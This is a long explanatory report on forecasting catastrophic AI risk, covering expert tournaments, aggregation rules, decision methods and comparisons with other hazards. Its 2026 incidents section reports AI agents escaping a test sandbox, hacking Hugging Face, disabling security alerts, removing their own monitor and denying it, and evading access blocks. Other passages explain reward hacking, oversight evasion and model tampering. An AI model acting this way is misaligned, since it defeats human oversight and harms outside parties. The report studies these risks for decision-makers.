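The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, with Tetlock among the researchers. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, over four stages, and wrote down their reasons so that others could challenge them. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Persuasive explanations could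 also win prizes.

The organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward good answers about 2100 without waiting until then. Participants also predicted what other specialists and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer they got. The idea is that careful people will converge on the best-supported answer, so predicting their views requires finding it. But this can also reward people for knowing the conventional view. Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. However, Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored better largely because they could predict other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

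The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives median estimates for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% |
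| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

(The figures for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament, because the funders worried that a public debate might spread dangerous ideas.)

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Specialists' estimate for extinction by AI was about eight times higher than the superforecasters'. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's view.

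Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. There are also more ordinary explanations. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* recalled waiting over a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Four months of slow written exchanges may be a poor test of whether experts can persuade each other, and a facilitated meeting like the one in IDEA might work better.

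The specialists were not a random sample either. Only about 30 AI specialists answered the questions on AI risk. About 42% of all the specialists, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members often work on existential risk. Involvement in the movement could have raised their estimates, but people may also join it because they have studied the danger and find it serious.

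Part of the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists came from disagreement about when AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction before 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% when the same people had forecast extinction by AI in the tournament without that condition. The median among the AI specialists who answered rose from 2% to 6%. With the same arrival date assumed, the specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the dispute was about what AGI would do.

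Although the two groups disagreed on the probability, they agreed on where more effort was needed. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks.

Wording can matter as much as expertise. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Professional forecasters would probably be swayed less, but the institute had not tested this in the tournament. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Anyone who commissions an estimate should ask the question in at least two ways and compare the answers.

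### How the short-term forecasts fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both specialists and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the average probability given to the actual results was 24.6% among specialists and 9.7% among superforecasters.

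The specialists gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is some reason to trust the specialists more about the pace of AI. The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. However, the participants overestimated progress in carbon capture. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

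Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than they would have by simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, though it didn't beat extending the trend. A board that can make only one improvement to its forecasts should probably ask more people and take the median.

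The institute also found that the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. More questions will have answers in 2030, but for now the short-term results cannot settle the argument about 2100.

### Newer panels, and forecasts by AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in its *Introducing LEAP*. Repeating questions shows how each group's forecasts change, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat, in 2026. In the panel's ninth round, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills over 10% of the world's population. Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating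 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Another large panel used very different definitions, so its result only appears to contradict this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

| Panel | What counted as a catastrophe | Chance by 2030 |
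|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 0.01% |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | The same | 0.35% |
| 2026 expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 0.3% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, about 800 times the minimum death toll in the Delphi study. A director who read only the headlines would see 0.3% in one and 10% in another, and might conclude that experts know nothing. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that only five risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards. These included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

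Comparing estimates with and without safeguards is more useful to a decision-maker than a single forecast. Sarma and colleagues argue that leaders have often ignored forecasts because they can't tell from a 20% chance of disaster whether their own decisions would change it. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI language models passed certain tests or if governments and companies adopted certain protections. The specialists thought the risk would be substantially higher if models passed the tests.

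On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest on a popular forecasting site, and others came second and fifth. The institute has started a public dashboard on which several AI models continually estimate the chance of catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a forecast from a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. With AI, any board can now afford a good second opinion on ordinary questions. But about a year before the contest, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the institute's researchers thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters. On extinction, AI models get no more feedback than people do, and much of their information comes from the same disputed arguments.

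### Three estimates and three answers

After collecting the estimates, somebody has to combine them. Take the three experts who put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and give them equal weight. The mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 20%) / 3 = 7.0%.

The median, or middle estimate, is 1%. A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiply the three experts' odds together and take the cube root:

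(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.0136.

Odds of 0.0136 equal a probability of about 1.3%.

Now suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a government can halve its probability by spending $20 billion.

| Rule | Combined probability | Expected saving | Worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | $35 billion | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | $6.7 billion | No |
| Median | 1% | $5 billion | No |

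The experts, the evidence and the price are the same in every row. Officials can choose the mean if they want the safeguard or the median if they oppose it, and seem to be following the science either way. The organisers should therefore choose the rule for combining the estimates before they see any.

There are good arguments for both the mean and the median. If a leader thinks the three experts are equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use, because a one-in-three chance that the danger is 20% is alarming whatever the other two believe. But the mean is easy to manipulate. If the most worried expert says 40% instead of 20%, the mean almost doubles to 13.7%, while the median stays at 1%. Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median, so using it can mean discarding a warning from the one person who has noticed something.

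The geometric mean treats a move from 0.1% to 1% much like a move from 1% to 10%, which suits estimates that differ by large factors. But it is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the lowest estimate is 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the result falls from 1.3% to 0.14%, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction at exactly zero. Among the other participants, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. When estimates vary this much, a leader should see the whole range as well as the combined figure.

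Sometimes the government can avoid the choice by calculating the probability above which the safeguard pays for itself. Here it is 4%, since half of 4% of $1 trillion is $20 billion. Experts who can't agree on a probability may find it easier to agree on whether it is above 4%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) used a related comparison in a survey of American national security professionals. A majority thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

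### Deciding without an agreed probability

Experts may disagree even about whether a probability is above or below 4%. Planners speak of "deep uncertainty" when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. One response is to look for a choice whose results would be tolerable whoever is right.

Minimax regret is a simple way to do this. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that future. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

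In an invented example, a government is considering self-spreading vaccines, which are viruses engineered to immunise wild animals by passing from one to another. They might remain harmless, or one might mutate and cause a human epidemic. The government can permit them, allow only a trial on a remote island, or ban them at home. Each cell shows the total cost, including lost benefits, with the regret in brackets, both in billions of dollars.

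| Option | Stays harmless | Causes an epidemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 (0) | 1,000 (700) | 700 |
| Island trial | 20 (20) | 400 (100) | 100 |
| Ban at home | 150 (150) | 300 (0) | 150 |

The ban still costs $300 billion in an epidemic because another country might release the virus. The island trial has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. A government that wanted only to minimize the worst possible cost would choose the ban.

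On the table's figures, the trial has the lowest expected cost if the chance of an epidemic is between about 3% and 57%. An expert who says 5% and one who says 50% can therefore both recommend the trial, while those who say 0.1% or 1% would still permit the vaccines.

Leaders who use minimax regret should know that it ignores likelihood, so a far-fetched future with a large enough loss can decide the result. The result can also change when someone adds an option that nobody chooses. Suppose officials consider a worldwide ban, which would cost $350 billion if the vaccine is harmless and $200 billion in an epidemic. The best available result in an epidemic is now $200 billion, so the largest regret of the trial rises to $200 billion, while that of the ban at home stays at $150 billion. Minimax regret now favours the ban at home, although the worldwide ban has the largest regret of the three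 restrictive options.

RAND researchers developed robust decision making, which relies less on any single rule. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying every disputed assumption. They look for the combinations of assumptions that make the policy fail, then change it or add another. Here, they might find that the island trial works unless the virus can survive in seabirds and monitoring takes more than a month to detect it. The government could then pay for weekly tests of the birds. The analysts wait until the end to ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about, which is often an easier question than the one they began with.

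The method shares a weakness with scenario planning, because a computer can vary only the assumptions somebody has thought to include. Sarma and colleagues note that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to the size of a possible catastrophe, while nobody can count the useful inventions that excessive rules prevented. They favour investments that would be useful in many futures, such as the ability to test new AI systems, along with agreed signs that would make leaders reconsider. But they doubt that leaders will act automatically when a sign appears, since AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

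### Whether to state a number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in October 2026, that probabilities of extinction do more harm than good. People usually trust a number more than a vague warning because most published probabilities, such as those in weather forecasts, come from tested methods. No such method exists for extinction by AI, so in their view the figures make guesses seem more reliable than they are. They also argue that governments must justify costly restrictions to citizens who may reasonably disagree, and that citing a panel's median estimate of 3%, for example, would not justify them.

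Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to estimates of existential risk from AI, not to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable. The 2022 tournament gives their objection considerable support, because the discussion achieved little and wording strongly affected the public's answers.

The usual reply is that leaders' decisions imply probabilities even when they don't state them. A government that turns down the $20 billion safeguard because of its cost is acting as though the chance of disaster is below 4%. Describing probabilities in words can also conceal disagreement. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia, a phrase they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had written down numbers, they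 would have noticed the disagreement before the report went out.

That reply is convincing for private deliberation but weaker as a defence of quoting a single figure in public, where people soon repeat the number without its definition, its range or the names of those who supplied it. A board can reasonably ask its advisers for numbers to find out where they disagree and what would change the decision, without treating the median as a measurement.

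## Advanced AI joins the list, and how it compares with other technologies, 2023 to 2026

When the tournament on existential risk ended in October 2022, AI catastrophe was still mostly a subject for specialists. Thirteen months later, heads of government discussed it at a summit. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser use a capable AI model, and some of the scientists whose work had made such models possible said publicly that they were worried.

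### From one sentence to an international report

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that hundreds of AI experts and other notable figures signed it. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, mechanism or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Boards still had reason to notice, because companies rarely warn that their own products could cause human extinction.

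In June 2023, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, polled 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Of these, 34% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years, 8% said within five, and the other 58% said it could never happen (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The chief executives showed little consensus about AI's risks and opportunities (Egan, *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*).

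The worried 42% were about 50 people at a virtual event. They were asked what AI could do, so someone who put the chance at 0.1% and someone who put it at 50% might both have said yes. None of the reported answers fit a person who expected the danger in thirty years. The poll is good evidence that chief executives had heard of the idea, but it is a poor measure of how likely they thought it was.

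Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the threat "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that AI would always run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a system they found unsafe.

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there declared that particular dangers arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and asked for a shared scientific report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may adopt useless rules if they act early and may act too late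 if they wait for proof. It covers research published before December 2025, and by July 2026 one of its main findings was out of date.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Leaders usually hear about a few ways AI could cause a catastrophe. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the views of 24 American experts on which laws and policies would help mitigate three harms: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Other sources add the concentration of power and slow damage to institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction rarely include a step-by-step account of how today's systems would lead to it. Boards need such an account because they can't put safeguards in place against a sequence of events that nobody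 has described.

Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs expert knowledge, materials and practical skill. An AI model can supply much of the knowledge and help troubleshoot failed experiments. For illustration, suppose one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, the expected number of willing and able attackers is 0.01. If AI raised the number of capable people to 10 million, the expected number of attackers would rise to 10, even if nobody became more malicious.

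Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a recent model outperformed 94% of experts at finding faults in virology procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Specialised biological tools have fewer protections. One survey found safeguards on only 3% of 375 tools. Another rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone could download them. But a test score measures knowledge, and an attacker would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. Experts disagree mainly about how much those barriers still protect people.

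A cyberattack becomes a catastrophe only if it disables something that many people need at once, such as electricity or payments. Skilled hackers are scarce, and each can work on only a few targets at a time, so software that does their job could multiply the number of attacks. In an American government competition, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Defenders can use the same systems to find and fix weaknesses first, and Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Even a severe attack would probably do less lasting harm than a pandemic, because engineers can usually restore computers.

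Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. The argument starts with training, in which developers reward a model for results they can measure, which are never quite the results they want. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, described by Willis and colleagues, a robot hand earned rewards when a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the observer.

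These mistakes were harmless because the systems could do so little. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a catastrophe: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a tendency to do so, and people must use it where it has the opportunity. An agent can have this tendency without hating people, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might therefore hide its actions or resist correction. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

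The report concluded that systems available in 2025 could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks. But the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some of the experts thought human extinction was plausible, while others thought AI would never have the necessary abilities or monitoring would detect the problem.

The risk that AI will concentrate power has less evidence behind it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse orders. If AI systems did those jobs, a small group could govern without anyone else's cooperation, and a tyranny might become permanent. The group might not need to hold office. Bengio and colleagues discuss "tampering", in which someone interferes with a model's training so that it secretly serves them after release. Researchers have trained simple hidden objectives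 into models, but nobody has established that tampering would work in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security to prevent it. The Delphi panel described earlier also ranked the concentration of power among the leading risks, but its ranking reflects concern more than observed events.

Damage to institutions would be gradual, so no single day's events would force a board to discuss it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, compares AI to climate change and speaks of a "slow-moving catastrophe" that wears down institutions and people's ability to run their own lives. Social media may offer a preview. Willis and colleagues explain that its algorithms promote posts that get engagement, and divisive posts get more of it, so users see more of them. AI also makes convincing falsehoods easy to produce, and one campaign in Argentina's 2023 presidential election used it to make a fake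 video of its opponent explaining a market in human organs. But the use of AI to manipulate opinion was not yet widespread in 2025. Trust in institutions also changes for many reasons, so it will be hard to tell how much of any decline is due to AI.

### The agent incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained the "end to end" attack and reported it to the police, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Bengio and colleagues had written that no general-purpose AI was known to have carried out a complete attack in the real world.

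OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other companies' systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they were trying to complete the tests, and that there is evidence OpenAI's training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

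Bengio has suggested how that could happen, in an essay quoted in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. If the program that grades an agent doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, and training makes that kind of cheating more common. Suppose an agent can solve a task honestly 40% of the time and by cheating 90% of the time, and the grader catches one cheat in five and withholds the reward. Cheating then earns a reward 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), so training favours it. The grader would have to catch more than about 56% of cheats before honest attempts earned rewards more often. Even then, the remaining cheating would be the kind the grader was worst at detecting.

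OpenAI later disclosed many more incidents. The table gives some of the clearest, with how each came to light.

| When | What the agent did | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Took over a disused German wiki | OpenAI knew but did not disclose it; Reuters reported it in September |
| 26 June | Found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it | OpenAI identified it in September |
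| July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack |
| 3 October | Switched off alerts for OpenAI's security team | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 October |
| 6 October | Removed its own monitor, then denied it | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 October |

In another case from June, an agent looking for public information entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. A government website blocked a different agent's request for hospital data, and the agent kept trying until it found a way around the controls. The agent questioned several times in its notes whether this was ethical, but it carried on. An AI model that graded the work marked some answers correct and did not consistently report the intrusion, which broadly fits Bengio's explanation.

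In October, an OpenAI agent that had been told not to send messages on the office chat system treated that instruction as permission to turn off the security alerts. OpenAI is still investigating whether its agents were overzealous or tend to avoid monitoring, and said in a report that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation" (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*). *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (ETV Bharat, 2026) notes that Anthropic has disclosed similar cases.

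These incidents show that agents in real systems sometimes break rules to finish a task, but they can't show how often. OpenAI itself warned against using them to measure frequency, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, and it admitted some only after other people had reported them. None came close to a global catastrophe, and people regained control each time. The delay in discovering one attack is more worrying, because an off switch of the kind LeCun described is useful only if someone knows when to press it. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it weeks afterwards.

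In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, assessed the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel offered two interpretations. The simpler is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and better isolation would solve the problem. The more serious is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. In that case, isolation that works today might fail against an agent that understands it. The panel thought that all three conditions for a loss of control had come together in a real system, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

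### Where RAND placed AI in 2024

For the assessment that the 2022 US law required, Willis and colleagues at RAND searched research databases for published, unclassified studies of six hazards and summarised what was known about each. They estimated likelihoods only where the evidence allowed. They also judged how good that evidence was and whether each risk would change over the next decade.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
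|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Seems to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
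| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear but incomplete geological record | Steady |
| Asteroid 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Steady or falling |

At these rates, the chance over the law's 30-year period is about 0.2% for a supereruption and about 0.0003% for the large asteroid. RAND offered no comparable number for AI, so leaders can't use its report to rank the six hazards by expected deaths. They also shouldn't treat the missing number as zero, because weak evidence leaves the risk uncertain in both directions.

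Willis and colleagues regarded AI as different in kind from the other five because, unlike an asteroid or a virus, it has no physical effect of its own. It makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over from humans within 30 years, and thought it unclear how a very capable system would cause a catastrophe. That was a fair summary of the literature in 2024. In the incidents of 2026, agents got access and evaded controls without being instructed to, which is a small part of the answer. The incidents don't show how an agent would get from there to a disaster that people could not stop.

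The assessment is least convincing on recovery. RAND listed ways to help people after the other hazards, such as stocks of food and medicine, but declared this "not applicable" to AI because the possible disasters were too uncertain to plan for. However, people would need much of the same help after a pandemic or a long power cut whether or not AI contributed to it, so planners don't have to know the cause to prepare.

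### AI beside older dangers

Teachers often introduce AI through a technology that executives already know. The choice affects which safeguards come to mind, so it helps to compare the hazards one feature at a time. (A model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and a suitable computer can run the model.)

| Feature | Advanced AI | Nuclear weapons and power | Engineered pathogens | Climate change | Ordinary cyber risk |
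|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Mostly private companies | States own the weapons, utilities most reactors | University, company and state laboratories | Nobody; almost everyone emits | Criminals and states attack; every company has targets |
| How many can build it | A few companies lead; many people can run published models | Nine states have weapons; about 30 countries run reactors | Few specialists, perhaps more with AI | Everyone contributes | Thousands of groups |
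| Physical choke points | Advanced chips and large data centres | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Companies that print DNA | Fossil fuel supply | Almost none |
| Is harm visible in advance? | Partly; models can behave differently in tests | Often, in a crisis or a failing plant | Rarely, until people fall ill | Yes, decades ahead | Weak points often are, the attack is not |
| Speed | Seconds to years | Minutes for missiles, hours for a meltdown | Weeks to months | Decades | Minutes to days |
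| Can people reverse it? | A company can withdraw its own model, but nobody can recall published weights | No | They can end an outbreak, but may not eradicate the virus | Very slowly | Usually, from backups |
| Everyday benefits | Large and growing | Electricity from reactors | Medical research | Energy from fossil fuels | Those of computers generally |
| Can the hazard pursue a goal? | Yes, if it is an agent | No | No, though it spreads and evolves | No | Usually only the attacker does |

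No other column matches the one for AI. AI has few leading developers, about as many as there are nuclear states, because a new system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But a published model is almost as easy to copy as a computer virus. AI's benefits are as widespread as those of fossil fuels, which makes restrictions expensive. Its entry in the last row has no real precedent among the other technologies.

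### What the comparisons teach

The comparison with nuclear weapons is right about rivalry and scarce materials. Governments can count advanced chips much as they count centrifuges, and each may fear that restraint will let the other side win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the simplest version, cooperation produces the most growth, but both players choose sabotage. The invented payoffs below show why, with America's number first and China's second.

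| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, America gets one point more by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

Root then adds the risk of a disaster that harms both countries, which could make cooperation possible. Suppose this risk lowers each country's score by 2 points on average unless both cooperate. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But a country that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging in return (−1) than by cooperating (−2). Fear of a shared disaster therefore makes an agreement stable only if each side can verify that the other is keeping it.

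Another lesson from the Cold War is that countries are less tempted to strike first when their rivals can survive an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient for similar reasons, so that the country could cope no matter who reached artificial general intelligence first.

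A course that compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons may leave directors wrongly believing that governments control the technology and are solely responsible for its risks. Unlike advanced AI, warheads aren't sold to the public, can't copy themselves, and can be dismantled without anyone losing a useful service.

Nuclear power is a better guide for companies. An accident at one AI developer could hurt all of them, as Three Mile Island hurt other utilities. The nuclear industry's lesson about shared causes of failure also applies to AI. If a bank, a hospital and a power company all use agents built on one model, a single flaw can make them all fail at once, and a second copy of the model provides no backup. Nuclear engineers' methods for calculating the odds of failure work badly for AI, however. Engineers know how often a valve sticks because valves are alike and stick for ordinary reasons,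 while a new AI model differs from the last and may behave differently when it detects a test.

Engineered pathogens share more with AI than nuclear weapons do. Both come out of research that also has great benefits, both can spread from a single release, and both depend on a few suppliers, of synthetic DNA or of chips, who are well placed to screen customers. Pandemic planners also know that an early response helps far more than a late one. But a virus cannot plan or anticipate how people will respond, and it stays roughly the same while people study it for years.

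The example of climate change is useful for teaching patience with gradual harm and for explaining why voluntary restraint fails when everyone gains from an activity and shares the damage. It is a misleading guide to how far ahead AI risks can be predicted. Physicists can estimate the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide decades ahead, while the AI scientists working on the 2026 report could not foresee its most important incident even a few months ahead.

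Most boards will compare AI with cyber risk first, since cyber risk is usually on their risk register already. The comparison is useful because limiting what an agent can reach, recording what it does and reporting incidents all come from cybersecurity, and the UN panel thought OpenAI had neglected the basics. But companies normally measure cyber risk by their own losses, so a director who treats AI as a cyber risk will prepare for stolen data and miss the harm to outsiders. Security teams also tend to look for an intruder, but in 2026 the intruder was sometimes the company's own software, working on a task the company had set.

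### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of published extinction probabilities, argue that AI does not need a special kind of policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because companies, laws and habits took that long to adapt. They expect the same delay to give people time to correct mistakes. They argue that an organisation will not give an important job to a system that has failed at minor ones, so dangerous flaws should appear while the stakes are low. They favour strengthening hospitals, software and democratic institutions against many kinds of harm, an approach they call resilience. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies because they think this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

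Jackson (2026) makes a related argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expecting more trouble but recommending a similar remedy. The paper draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and that leave no time to correct errors. AI agents make such systems faster and more complex, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents". Most would be far smaller than a global catastrophe, but their combined costs could use up much of what AI earns.

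Jackson concludes that resilience is also a competitive advantage. Suppose two countries each earn $100 billion a year from AI, but accidents cost the first $40 billion a year and the second only $10 billion. If the first starts two years earlier, it is $120 billion ahead when the second begins. The second then gains $30 billion a year and catches up in four years. The argument should appeal to boards because it presents safety as profitable. But it applies only to accidents that a country survives, and a firm can still leave outsiders to pay for the largest accidents.

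The opposing view is that the comparison with electricity fails for a system with goals, because such a system can search for ways around its safeguards. Suppose three safeguards stand between an agent and the internet, and each has a flaw in one of 100 places. A random fault that hits one place in each safeguard has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through all three. An agent that tests the safeguards one after another, and can tell when it has passed each, needs at most 300 attempts. Multiplying small probabilities works for pumps and valves, but it would understate the risk from this agent. The agent that kept trying after a government website had blocked it behaved much like the one in this example.

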